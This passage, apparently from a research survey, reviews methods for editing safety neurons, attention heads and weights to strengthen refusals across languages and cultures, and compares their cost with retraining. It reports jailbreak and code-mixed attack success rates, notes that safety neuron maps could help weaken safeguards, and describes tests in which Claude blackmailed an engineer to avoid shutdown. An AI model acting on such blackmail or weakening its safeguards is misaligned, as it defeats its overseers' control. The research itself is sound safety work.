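Later work has confirmed that small groups of neurons can have a large effect on refusals, but researchers disagree about where these neurons are. Chen and colleagues searched only the MLP blocks. In Llama 2 7B, Zhao and colleagues found 77% of safety neurons in attention, and most of the effect came from the early layers. *NeuronTune* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found safety neurons in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with a peak around layer 13 of 32. The variation comes partly from differences between the models and in how a neuron is defined, but how the neurons are selected clearly matters too.

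In *SafeEvo* (October 2026), Yu, Huang and colleagues looked for refusal circuits in three models that had received no safety training but already refused 16–48% of the harmful requests in one test. They froze the weights, gave every MLP neuron an on-off switch, and adjusted the switches until a small selection could produce refusals without the other MLP neurons. The selected neurons contained less than 1% of the parameters. With only these MLP neurons switched on, the models refused every harmful request in a test set from a different source. Safety training therefore seems to strengthen a behaviour the model has already learned from ordinary text.

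But a 100% refusal rate doesn't show that the circuit recognises harm, because a stripped-down model that answered every prompt with an apology would also score 100%. Separate searches in the same model gave different circuits, which shared on average only 26% of their combined neurons. This finding is more useful for editing, because it suggests that there is no single set of safety neurons and that the 20,000 reported in 2024 were one workable set among many.

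### Strengthening refusals

Zhao and colleagues trained only the safety neurons they had identified and froze the rest of the model, a method they call SN-Tune. They trained for one pass over 50 documents in which a model declines a harmful request. For Llama 3 8B, they measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. They averaged it over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

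Behrouzi and colleagues used far more data, 20,000 examples, but trained far fewer numbers. They grouped safety neurons that respond to similar prompts and gave each group one shared update. Suppose 100 safety neurons in a layer have 4,096 input weights each. Training them separately means setting 409,600 numbers, but training them in three groups means setting only 12,288. Half of the examples paired harmful requests with refusals, and the other half paired ordinary questions with answers. The harmful requests in training were direct, while the test prompts were jailbreaks, so the model had to generalise.

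NeuronTune adjusts how strongly neurons fire. To choose them, Pan and colleagues compared a neuron's activation for a harmful question alone, a, with its activation when a jailbreak surrounds the question, b. If P(u) is the probability of a safe answer when the neuron's activation is u, its attribution score is

C = (b − a) ∫₀¹ P′(a + t(b − a)) dt

This adds up the slope along the whole path from a to b, which avoids the error of treating a curve as a straight line. If nothing else in the model changes, C is exactly P(b) − P(a). The researchers picked neurons that support safe answers and others that support useful answers to harmless questions, then trained one scaling factor for each. They adjusted the factors on one part of the data and tested them on another, which discourages settings that suit only a few examples.

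Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, made models refuse harmful requests without any training, by setting selected rows of their weight matrices to zero. Each row produces one number in a layer's output. Using 64 pairs of matched harmful and harmless prompts for each kind of harm, they scored rows by estimating how much each one pushed the model towards complying with harmful requests in particular. They skipped rows that matter for ordinary text and zeroed the highest-scoring of the rest. They compared methods of choosing rows on five models, then tested this edit on four.

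| Method and model | Examples | Part changed | Safety | Refusals of harmless prompts | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SN-Tune, Llama 3 8B | 50 | Under 1% of parameters | Attack success 65.5% → 2.0% | Absent from the main comparison | MMLU 65.2% → 67.3% |
| NeST, average of 10 models | 20,000 | 0.4 million trained numbers, about 0.005% of parameters | Attack success 44.5% → 1.1% | 0.9% of ordinary questions | MMLU 60.9% → 57.2% |
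| NeuronTune, Llama 3.1 8B | No count given | 2,000 neurons, about 0.4% of those in the MLPs | Refusal of attacks 10.8% → 49.7% | 2% → 3% of ordinary requests | MMLU 64.4% → 60.9% |
| Row edit, Llama 3.1 8B, hate and crime | 64 pairs per kind of harm | 1–2% of rows | Refusal of harmful requests raised to 82–95% | 30% → 57–88% of borderline requests | GSM8K down 22–34 points |

MMLU tests general knowledge and GSM8K tests school mathematics. Each method had its own safety test, so the safety figures can't rank the methods.

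SN-Tune's result from 50 examples is the most attractive for a company with little data, but it did not hold up well elsewhere. When Behrouzi and colleagues tried SN-Tune on ten models, the average attack success rate was 50.4%, compared with 44.5% for the untouched models. On a second set of jailbreaks, SN-Tune lowered the rate only from 38.7% to 33.2%. They were promoting a rival method and may not have found the best settings for SN-Tune. But the original study judged answers by looking for certain words, which can miss a harmful answer that opens with an apology, whereas the retest used another language model as the judge.

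The choice of judge also affects NeST's figures. With a different judging model, the average attack success rate was 17.0% before the edit, instead of 44.5%, and 3.9% after it. NeST changes more weights than the number it trains, because it adds each shared update to every neuron in the group. A version with a separate update for each neuron trained 5.3 million numbers on average, so the standard version probably changes about that many weights, or 0.07% of the model.

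The low refusal rates for harmless prompts offer limited reassurance because the tests did not focus on the hardest cases, requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Behrouzi and colleagues tested ordinary reasoning questions from the same collection as their harmless training examples, and Pan and colleagues tested everyday instructions. Eswar and colleagues show that an edit can look precise on one set of harmless prompts and still cause many refusals on another. On Llama 3.1 8B, their edited model refused at most 8% of the harmless prompts that matched their harmful ones in the hate and crime tests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous, it refused 57–88%, up from 30% before the edit.

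NeuronTune can trade safety against usefulness by changing how many neurons it adjusts. With 500 safety neurons and 500 usefulness neurons, Llama 3.1 8B refused 41% of attacks and 1% of ordinary requests. With 2,000 safety neurons and 500 usefulness neurons, it refused 84% of attacks and 7% of ordinary requests, but the entropy of its answers to the attack prompts, a measure of their variety, fell from 5.3 to 3.3 bits. When the researchers did not train the scaling factors, the model refused 94% of attacks, but the entropy was only 1.7 bits, which usually means repetitive text. The method therefore needs to control carefully how much it changes the neurons, as well as choose the right ones.

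Part of the difficulty is that the same neurons can support both safety and usefulness. Chen and colleagues found a substantial overlap between safety neurons and helpfulness neurons, and setting the shared neurons the way helpfulness training sets them made the models less safe. Pan and colleagues found far less overlap, with only 64 to 104 shared neurons when they selected up to 2,000 of each kind. Their method gives each shared neuron a scaling factor that compromises between the two goals.

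The row edit's results also depended on the kind of harm. For medical and legal requests, Eswar and colleagues had to remove 5–10% of the rows to get enough refusals. Near the upper end of that range, the model could no longer solve any of the mathematics problems, and its MMLU score fell by about 45 points. In their main test of whether location matters, removing the chosen rows made the model refuse 81% of hateful requests, compared with 27% when they removed random rows from the same layers. Yet two methods of scoring rows produced sets with only 3–6% of their combined rows in common, and removing either set worked. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that many different circuits can produce refusals.

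It also means that finding the same neurons twice is poor evidence that they are the right ones. Behrouzi and colleagues found a 90% overlap between the safety neurons they identified with two collections of harmful prompts, and took this as a sign of a stable safety structure. But Eswar and colleagues' tests of ordinary text prediction show that a consistent ranking can be badly wrong. Ranking rows by average activation gave almost the same order from 8 texts as from 128, yet removing the 30% of rows ranked least important destroyed the model's ability to predict text.

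Yu and colleagues report a better balance when developers choose the circuit before safety training and train only that circuit. This lowered the average attack success rate from about 5.2% to 2.9% compared with ordinary training on refusals, and from about 8.6% to 2.2% compared with ordinary preference training. Across all the tests, the circuit-trained models refused 58% fewer harmless requests than ordinarily trained ones and kept 99.6% of their original abilities. Circuits also did better than random selections of the same size, so the case for choosing carefully is stronger here than in the Indonesian experiment of Nur'aini and colleagues, where random heads did almost as well.

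### Why English patches often fail elsewhere

Zhao and colleagues used prompts in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese to locate each language's safety neurons. Any two languages typically shared less than 30% of these neurons, and the researchers conclude that safety does not transfer between languages. If they are right, training the English neurons would leave most of the Amharic ones unchanged.

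Low overlap alone doesn't prove this, because Yu and colleagues found little overlap even between circuits from separate searches in the same model. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) tested it directly in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*. They used English prompts to find safety neurons, then increased those neurons' activations while the model answered in other languages. Unsafe answers fell in several languages, but by very different amounts. Languages with little text also shared fewer safety neurons with English.

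Liang and colleagues explain the difference by the direction of the neurons' activations. Amplifying the activations doesn't change their direction, so it can't help much when the direction is wrong. Suppose two safety neurons have activations of (1, 0) when the model recognises a harmful request in English. If a harmful request in another language produces (0.8, 0.6), doubling the activations gives (1.6, 1.2), which contains a strong English signal. If the request instead produces (0.1, 1), doubling gives (0.2, 2), and the English signal remains weak.

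Corrections to facts have a similar problem. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) summarises an experiment with ROME and MEMIT in eight languages, in which English edits often did not carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. A ROME edit affects another question only to the extent that the two questions' activations overlap, and a question in Hindi or Tamil may overlap little with its English version. The company would have to check each correction in Amharic, even if it worked perfectly in English.

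Users also mix languages within a sentence. In another experiment that Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee describe, the attack success rate rose from about 9% for English requests to 69% when the same requests mixed in another language. The models gave less attention to the words that signalled danger, and a method that restored this attention recovered about 80% of the lost safety. Tests in pure Amharic would miss this problem in a chatbot for Ethiopia, where users may put English terms into Amharic sentences.

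### Carrying safety from English to other languages

Liang and colleagues tried to correct the pattern itself by calculating new weights for the safety neurons. For one layer, let each row of a matrix X be the vector that enters the layer for a harmful prompt in Bengali, say. Let each column of W hold the input weights of one safety neuron. The neurons' response, before the function σ, is then XW. If Y is the response they should give, taken from the same prompts in English, the shortfall is

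D = Y − XW

The edit adds a matrix Δ to W, and XΔ should be as close as possible to D. It should also have little effect on harmless prompts, whose vectors form the rows of another matrix Z, and the change should be small. The researchers therefore minimise

J(Δ) = ‖XΔ − D‖² + γ‖ZΔ‖² + λ‖Δ‖²

The numbers γ and λ set the importance of protecting harmless prompts and of keeping the change small. At the minimum, the derivative is zero:

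Xᵀ(XΔ − D) + γZᵀZΔ + λΔ = 0

Collecting the terms in Δ gives the solution, M:

M = (XᵀX + γZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹XᵀD

In a simple example, a single safety neuron has two inputs. A harmful Bengali prompt has the vector (1, 1), a harmless one has (1, 0), and the neuron's response to the harmful prompt is too low by 1. Without the term for harmless prompts, and with λ close to zero, the smallest correction adds 0.5 to both weights. This corrects the response to the harmful prompt but also raises the response to the harmless one by 0.5. With the term, the correction adds 1 to the second weight only, so the response to the harmful prompt rises by the full 1 and the response to the harmless one doesn't change.

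A few prompts can't determine thousands of weights reliably, so the researchers also limit Δ to a small number of independent patterns, its rank r. Let Q be the matrix in brackets in the formula for M, and factor it as Q = RᵀR. The quantity to minimise can then be rewritten as

J(Δ) = ‖R(Δ − M)‖² + constant

The best RΔ of rank r keeps only the r strongest patterns in RM, which a standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds. Multiplying the result by R⁻¹ gives the edit:

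Δ* = R⁻¹(RM)ᵣ

The developer needs only one calculation per layer and no gradual training. The result is approximate because the derivation ignores σ. The penalty for harmless prompts reduces side effects but does not rule them out.

The researchers tested seven small models on 313 harmful requests in English and in machine translations into seven other languages. For two of the larger models, the table gives the number of answers that a judging model rated unsafe.

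| Language | Llama 3.2 3B before | Llama 3.2 3B after | Qwen2.5 7B before | Qwen2.5 7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| Japanese | 79 | 34 | 39 | 9 |
| Thai | 22 | 4 | 27 | 12 |
| Indonesian | 19 | 5 | 21 | 6 |
| Bengali | 110 | 65 | 98 | 60 |
| Hebrew | 39 | 46 | 48 | 24 |

The edit made answers safer in most languages. Bengali started with the most unsafe answers, and about one in five Bengali answers were still unsafe after the edit. Hebrew answers became slightly less safe in both Llama models. MPO, a method that trains the model on preferences in several languages, reduced unsafe answers more on average than the edit did in all five Qwen models, but not in the Llama models. Using both methods usually worked best. In Qwen2.5 7B, the combination left 11 unsafe answers in Bengali.

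General ability mostly changed little. Llama 3.2 3B kept its score of 32.8% on multilingual mathematics, while Qwen2.5 3B dropped from 47.2% to 44.9% on multilingual general knowledge. But the choice of harmless prompts was critical. In Llama 3.2 1B, leaving out one of the two sets of harmless prompts that protect useful abilities reduced the mathematics score from 18.4% to 11.0%. Leaving out the other reduced it to 0.1% and made the model much less safe. Results were similar for every rank from 4 to 512.

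Liang and colleagues did not test whether the edited models refuse harmless requests, so some of the improvement may come from refusing too much. Meaningless answers also count as safe, and small models often write poorly in languages such as Bengali. The researchers say the calculation used a small number of prompts but don't say how many. To try the edit, the Ethiopian company would need the same harmful requests in English and Amharic, a set of harmless requests, and Amharic speakers to read the answers.

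### Changing attention heads

Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee recommend another method for groups that cannot afford full retraining. They describe it as finding the attention heads most responsible for harmful behaviour in each of ten languages and changing about 3% of the parameters. The original study, *Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025), covered twelve languages and chose the heads differently. Ten is the number of languages in MultiJail, one of the study's collections of harmful requests.

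The researchers chose heads by their effect on harmless tasks in each language, such as classifying news, naming capitals and giving antonyms. They showed the model examples with the answers shuffled, then replaced one head's activation with its average from correctly solved examples. They considered a head more important the more this raised the probability of the right answer. The selected heads therefore help the model work in a language, but the researchers did not measure harmful output when selecting them.

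The harmful behaviour comes in at the next step. The researchers compared the model's weights with those of a copy that had learned to give harmful answers. If H is the difference, they changed the output weights W of the selected heads to

W′ = W − λH

In an 8-billion-parameter model, the 3% of parameters that the researchers changed were spread across 512 of the 1,024 attention heads. The share is small because they changed only one weight matrix in each of those heads and no MLP weights.

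A version that uses the same heads for all languages reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attack success rate on MultiJail from 43% to 26% in English and from 52% to 22% in Tamil, but only from 34% to 32% in Bengali. On XThreatBench, the researchers' own test, Phi 3.5 became less safe in five of the twelve languages. In Thai, for example, its attack success rate rose from 5% to 16%. General ability was nearly unchanged, with Llama's MMLU score falling from 73% to 72.9%. The study did not measure whether the models refused more harmless requests.

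The results for languages with little text are hard to interpret because the figures for the unedited models conflict. In the discussion of the language-by-language version, attack success on MultiJail is often above 60% before the edit and rarely below 40% after it. In the table for the shared version, the same unedited models range from 5% to 52%. Both sets of results suggest that the method helps less reliably in these languages than in English. Still, the method has one practical advantage for the Ethiopian company, because choosing the heads requires only simple tasks in Amharic, which are much easier to collect than harmful requests with suitable refusals.

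### Harm that toxicity tests miss

A chatbot that refuses every dangerous request can still offend people. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee describe an evaluation of small and medium-sized models across 11 cultures and 11 subjects, including religion, migration and corruption. Some models looked safe on standard toxicity tests, but local annotators judged some of their answers insensitive or harmful.

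Toxicity tests mostly check for hostile language such as insults and threats. If an Ethiopian user asks for advice about a religious fast, a chatbot might politely call fasting an outdated custom and suggest a good breakfast. No word in that answer is toxic, and someone unfamiliar with the custom may see nothing wrong with it. The safety neurons in the experiments above would probably not help either, because researchers found them using requests for dangerous or hateful content, and this user asked for neither.

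In the same study, researchers collected preferences from annotators in their own cultural settings and used ordinary preference training to train the models on those preferences. The models gave harmful answers much less often and answered questions as well as before or better. A targeted edit for the same purpose would also need local judgements, to find the relevant neurons and to check the result.

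### When a few neurons carry most of the safety

If a model's refusals depend heavily on a few neurons, anything that disturbs those neurons, even ordinary training, can make it unsafe. Behrouzi and colleagues tested ten models that other developers had adapted for purposes such as medicine, finance or another language. On average, attacks on the adapted models succeeded 53.8% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the originals. For a version of Phi-4-mini adapted for Chinese, the rate rose from 25.7% to 58.0%. The company could cause the same damage by training its chatbot on Ethiopian customs. A map of safety neurons could also help someone weaken a model's safeguards on purpose, a risk that Eswar and colleagues acknowledge.

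One response is to repair the model afterwards. Behrouzi and colleagues identified safety neurons in each original model, then trained the same neurons in the adapted version, which lowered the average attack success rate to 0.8%. This works only if the adapted model keeps the original's structure, and developers must remember to repeat it after every round of training.

Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent the damage. They reasoned that training on a new task alters neurons that support many abilities, and that safety suffers when these are also safety neurons. So they strengthened only the safety neurons outside that shared group. After later training on mathematics, Llama 2 7B had a harmful score of 26%, compared with 41% without this precaution. For Mistral 7B, the scores were 41% with the precaution and 79% without it.

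SafeNeuron, a 2026 method by Wang, Liang and colleagues, aims to spread safety behaviour across more neurons. It freezes the known safety neurons during safety training, so the model has to learn the behaviour in other neurons as well. *NeuronGuard* (2026) instead suppresses the strongest safety neurons during training. It finds them with a linear classifier in each layer and repeats the search at regular intervals, because new neurons take over the role as the weights change.

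Freezing and suppressing neurons during training could have different effects. Suppose a model refuses when its neurons contribute a total of at least 10 units towards refusal, and a small group already contributes 9. If training freezes that group, the other neurons have to learn to contribute only 1 more unit. If training suppresses the group completely, the others have to learn to contribute all 10, and the total is 19 once the group is active again. The model could then lose the small group and still refuse, because the other neurons contribute 10 units on their own. After freezing, the same loss would leave only 1 unit. In a real model, suppressing neurons that have other functions might also harm those functions during training.

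The finding that many different circuits can produce refusals does not show that safety is already well spread out. Eswar and colleagues point out that their tests show only that a set of rows is sufficient to install refusals, not which rows a model needs in order to keep refusing. Two circuits can also share a few neurons that both depend on. Spreading safety more widely also makes later editing harder. If the company wanted to strengthen refusals in Amharic afterwards, it would have more neurons to find and change, and a small edit might achieve less.

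## Comparing the cost and results with retraining

Reports of targeted edits usually count the examples used to make the edit but not the data used to find its target. SN-Tune's 50 training documents, for example, do not include the harmful prompts needed to find the safety neurons. The Ethiopian company would have to pay for that search, and then for testing and running the edited model. Ordinary retraining needs no search, so editing costs less overall only if its other savings exceed the cost of the search.

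### Where the costs arise

Finding the parts of a model to edit can take far more data than editing them. To find culture neurons, CAPE used 10 million tokens of text per culture and another 100 million per language, for a total of 660 million. Amharic Wikipedia is probably too small to supply 100 million tokens. CULNIG used 12,701 questions about 16 countries and regions, or roughly 800 for each. The company could use these questions, since BLEnD is public and covers Ethiopia, but it couldn't use the same ones to test the result.

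Making the edit often takes less work than any other step. Testing takes more, because every candidate layer, strength or learning rate needs a trial, and local people have to read the open-ended answers.

The methods differ in their running costs. Naming the country in the prompt adds a few tokens to every request. A steering vector adds almost no computation, but the company has to host the model on software that lets it change activations. Changes stored in the weights add no computation unless they make the answers longer. When the company moves to a newer model, it can keep its prompt and local examples, but it must repeat the search for neurons and rebuild any steering vector.

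### Five options for 500 local examples

The figures in this example are illustrative. The company has 500 Amharic questions, each answered by five local people, and an open model with 8 billion weights. It uses 200 questions to make each change, 100 to choose settings, and 200 for the final test. Each training example is 100 tokens long, and training goes through the 200 examples ten times, for 200,000 tokens in all. The company rents one processor that performs 100 trillion operations per second.

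A model needs about two operations per weight to process a token. Full fine-tuning needs about six, because it also has to work out how to change each weight:

6 × 8 billion × 200,000 = 9.6 × 10¹⁵ operations

The processor does this in 96 seconds. Training an adapter takes about four operations per weight, or 64 seconds.

| Option | Numbers to set | Needed besides the 500 examples | Time to make one version |
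|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the country | None | Nothing | None |
| Steering vector at one layer | 4,096, plus the strength | 200 pairs of prompts, without answers | 3 seconds |
| Training the output vectors of 3,000 selected neurons | 12 million | CULNIG's 12,701 questions | 1 minute, after a search of 30 minutes |
| Adapter of rank 8 throughout the model | 21 million | Nothing | 1 minute |
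| Full fine-tuning | 8 billion | About 128 GB of memory, more than most single processors have | 1.5 minutes |

CULNIG would take 30 minutes, assuming 150 tokens per question and two controls that each take as long as the main calculation. Finding the neurons with CAPE would take about 29 hours.

The selected neurons have more than half as many parameters as the adapter, so the edit's smaller size is not a strong reason to expect it to need fewer training examples.

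Computing time hardly affects the choice because people's time costs much more. If each local answer takes two minutes, the 2,500 answers take 83 hours. If two local judges each spend a minute on every test answer from all five options, they need another 33 hours. A method can reduce the 83 hours only if it works with fewer examples, which is the main potential advantage of targeted editing.

The company may find it hard to tell whether a method keeps that promise. Suppose the adapter and the selected neurons differ on 32 of the 200 test questions, with the adapter right on 20 of them and the neurons right on 12. The adapter scores 4 percentage points higher, but two equally good methods would differ by at least that much by chance about one time in five.

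Choosing the settings that score best on the tuning questions can also make them look better than they are. Suppose the company tries 100 combinations of layer and strength on its 100 tuning questions, and every combination has a true accuracy of 40%. If the results were independent, the best combination would still score about 52% by luck. Neighbouring layers and strengths give similar results, so the actual exaggeration would be smaller, but the company should trust only the score on the 200 questions it kept back.

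Given these costs, the company should start by naming the country in the prompt, then train an adapter while keeping the country in the prompt. Steering is worth trying if the prompt makes the chatbot write in stereotypes, because the vector needs no local answers. Training selected neurons makes sense if somebody has already found which ones to train or if the adapter damages other abilities. Full fine-tuning is hard to justify because the company has so few examples and would have to store a complete model for every culture.

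### What a fair comparison requires

A comparison between an edit and retraining should give both methods the same examples, including those used only to find what to edit. If CULNIG uses 12,701 questions to find neurons, the adapter should be able to train on them too. The adapter also needs proper tuning. If a researcher tries 100 combinations of layer and strength for a steering vector but only one learning rate for the adapter, the difference in results mostly reflects how much each method was tuned.

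The unedited model should be tested with a prompt that names the culture. In the earlier example, the chatbot answered 25% of questions correctly without the country's name and 55% with it. An edit that raised the score from 25% to 50% would do worse than adding one sentence that names the country, even though it would seem to double the chatbot's cultural knowledge.

### A sixfold gain that depended on the baseline

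The best-known weight edit of 2026 had this kind of problem, although it concerned mathematics. On November 2, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that they had asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to improve a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, without training it. Astra changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on a test of following instructions tripled. The MIT researchers call the approach weight-space programming and predict that language models will soon optimise neural network weights directly.

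The small model had a known fault. In thinking mode, where it reasons at length before answering, it often repeated the same lines until it ran out of tokens. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the repair. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a repetitive version of the same reasoning. From these it built a direction u for looping, in the same way as a steering vector. Then it changed the output vectors w of 64 neurons in each of two layers:

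w′ = w − 6(u · w)u

Subtracting (u · w)u once would remove the part of w that points towards looping. Subtracting it six times reverses that part and makes it five times as large, so the neurons push the model away from looping. On practice problems, removing that part from every neuron in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, and the final edit raised it to 55%. Using a random direction instead gave 12.5%.

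Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes a run of the unedited model with the same token limit and with thinking mode off, as its makers recommend.

| Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 score (%) | Answers that reached the token limit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited, thinking on | 7.9 | 93.0 |
| Edited, thinking on | 48.1 | 33.1 |
| Unedited, thinking off | 44.0–51.7 | 0.3 |

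The range in the last row depends on how the answers are counted. Changing a single setting therefore gave about the same score as the edit. In another replication that Novaknown describes, the edited model with thinking off scored 2.2 points lower than the unedited one. Takehi and colleagues reply that turning off thinking avoids the fault without repairing it. That is a fair answer for someone who needs thinking mode, but it doesn't support the claim that the edit made the model six times better at mathematics.

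The MIT team's results on Gemma 3 270M support the same conclusion. Astra's best edit raised that model's score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The edit to Qwen had removed the looping that kept it from finishing answers it could already work out, but Gemma rarely loops, and Astra could not add the ability Gemma lacked. If the model lacks the answers to some of the 86 questions the Ethiopian company's chatbot got wrong even when the prompt named the country, editing would not supply them either.

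Finding this small edit also took considerable work. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, reports that Astra's most successful attempt took 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours lost to an outage, and 80 runs of Python code. Astra could also run the model on up to 50 batches of problems or texts. Barry found in the published logs that Astra took 15 minutes to find the direction but about 8 hours to choose the neurons and the strength. He made those choices with a standard optimisation method instead, which took about a minute per calculation. Using Astra's direction and layers, his version changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit and scored 51.7%, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test.

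Maier (2026) adds in *Weight-Space Programming* that the MIT team made only one attempt at each budget, so nobody knows how much the results of a second attempt would differ. With 25 batches instead of 50, the edited model scored 14.1%.

### Whether the chosen weights mattered

*A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) makes the comparison with training that the MIT team left out. Syed had the same Qwen model answer practice problems with thinking off, kept the correct answers, and rewrote them as examples of thinking that ends. He then summed the size of each weight's gradient over these examples and trained only the weights with the largest sums. For comparison, he trained the same number of randomly chosen weights. The table gives MATH-500 scores (%) in thinking mode with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

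| Weights trained | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39.0 | Not tested |
| 1,398 | 42.9 | 16.3 |
| 139,750 | 45.5 | 43.4 |

The unedited model scored 15.4%. Choosing the right weights made a large difference when the edit changed 1,398 weights but almost none when it changed 139,750, which is still only 0.016% of the model. Random heads also did nearly as well as selected ones in Nur'aini and colleagues' Indonesian experiment. Searching for the best parts to edit may therefore be unnecessary for an edit of ordinary size, although stopping a model from looping is a simpler change than teaching it about a culture.

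An ordinary LoRA adapter and the unedited model with thinking off both scored 41.0%. Targeted training matched both and did slightly better in some runs. Training 1,398 weights on 50 examples took about two minutes and gave an average score of 39.6%. Syed drew those examples from a pool of 7,111 that took nearly an hour of computing to generate, though generating only 50 would have been much quicker. The whole project, including failed runs, cost about $49.

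The ranking also depended on how many tokens the model could use. With up to 32,768 tokens, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and the 1,398-weight edit scored 45.7%. With up to 4,096, Astra's edit scored 6.7% and the other scored 39.5%. At the higher limit, Astra's edit used about 22,000 tokens per answer, three times as many as the other edit, which would triple the cost of each answer. A company that compared the edits at only one limit could easily choose the wrong one for its users.

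Syed did more than repair a fault when he added his 139,750-weight edit, at half strength, to Astra's edit. The model scored 62.2% at the higher limit, compared with 44–52% for the unedited model with thinking off. He chose the strength from three values using the test problems, so the score is somewhat inflated, but the weakest of the three still gave 59.8%.

The experiments also make the line between steering, editing and training less clear. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that Astra's edit amounts to activation steering. It pushes the residual stream along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on the current activations. Syed found that training had concentrated on a few channels whose activations hardly vary. If such a channel's value stays near μ, changing its output vector by d adds roughly μd at every token. Adding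 three fixed vectors to the unedited model worked about as well as an edit confined to these channels. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses an approximation for small changes to derive the conditions under which steering can reproduce the effect of fine-tuning. When two methods would change the model in nearly the same way, the company can choose the one that is cheaper to find and run.

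### Adapting values without looking inside the model

In May 2026, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, introduced a method called DISCA that needs no map of the model and no access to its activations. It uses the World Values Survey to write four descriptions for a country, one each for young, middle-aged and older people and one for the country as a whole. The model faces a choice between options A and B under each description and once without any. If z is the model's score for an option, its preference is

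δ = z(B) − z(A)

DISCA mainly moves the model to the average of the four preferences. If the descriptions give preferences of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, and using the descriptions would raise how often a model that starts at −0.3 chooses B from 43% to 62%. The method also makes a small correction, which is smaller when the four preferences differ more. Finally, it pulls each decision towards a running average of its earlier decisions for the same country.

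The researchers tested this on dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups of people or animals. The dilemmas measure six preferences, such as sparing the young or the larger group, and the score is how far the model's preferences are from the ones people in that country had expressed. They compared several methods on the model Phi-4 across 20 countries.

| Method | Distance from local preferences (lower is better) |
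|---|---|
| DISCA | 0.346 |
| Prompts describing six kinds of people, combined | 0.364 |
| Activation steering | 0.430 |
| Prompt describing the country's values | 0.452 |
| Unchanged model | 0.454 |

Steering reduced the distance by about 5%, while DISCA reduced it by 24%. This is a poor result for steering, though it comes from only one steering method on one model. The prompt describing the country's values had almost no effect, whereas naming the country was very effective on Veselovsky and colleagues' factual questions, so a prompt can be a strong baseline for facts but a weak one for moral choices.

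Much of DISCA's gain may have little to do with culture. By the last of a country's 310 dilemmas, the running average has a weight of 93% and the dilemma itself only 7%. If the running average is 0.4, a dilemma with a preference of 1.5 ends at 0.48 and one with −0.5 ends at 0.34, so the model gives nearly the same answer to both. The distance measure rewards less extreme choices, as Dao-Sy and colleagues acknowledge. When they gave the method descriptions from the wrong country, the distance increased by at most 0.003 in a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and by about 0.02 in one with 14 billion. Simply averaging the four descriptions, with the same running average, did slightly better than the full method.

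DISCA also needs extra computation for each decision, because it reads the dilemma under five conditions and in both orders of the options, for a total of ten runs. It also needs a list of options, so a chatbot that writes freely has to produce several passages first for DISCA to choose from. In one such test, when the prompts did not name the country, DISCA raised the number of local foods, places and other items in the chosen passages from 8 to 47, while plain averaging raised it to 49. When the prompts did name the country, DISCA lowered the number. For the Ethiopian company's questions about snacks and holidays, the short prompt is still the better choice.

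### Improving the training data

Better examples can also make retraining much cheaper. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in tests with fictional scenarios. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples, or 30 million tokens, in which an assistant faces a similar temptation and resists it. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such data it fell to about 1%. The researchers then got the same result with 3 million tokens of conversations in which users describe their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Training on these conversations also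 improved the model's behaviour on a broader automated audit, but training on the test-like cases had not.

The quality of the answers accounted for most of the effect. Claude drafted the answers and then revised them to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without this revision, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. An adapter trained on carelessly written examples is therefore a weak baseline to compare an edit against, even if the researcher tunes its learning rate well.

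The company can't copy the method directly. Its 500 examples contain about 50,000 tokens, a sixtieth of the smaller dataset, and a model that gives American answers about Ethiopia could not reliably write more examples. But local people could also explain their answers, for example by writing that many families avoid animal products during a fast, which would help the model with meals that no question mentions. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models learned facts about Anthropic's principles better from ordinary documents than from conversations containing the same information, so short articles about local customs might teach more than question-and-answer pairs. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also affect what a model learns later. Two models trained on different descriptions of their intended values could adopt different values from identical fine-tuning.

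Retraining may still be unreliable despite good results in one series of experiments. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An adapter that answers the company's test questions correctly may still give American advice when a user asks it to plan a school event, so the company should test it on tasks unlike the training examples.

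### Subtracting one training run from another

Weight arithmetic is a compromise between editing and retraining, since it uses training to find a direction in the weights. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes how to train one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another copy to show the opposite. If θ stands for the original weights and θ₊ and θ₋ for those of the two copies, the edited weights are

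θ′ = θ + k(θ₊ − θ₋)

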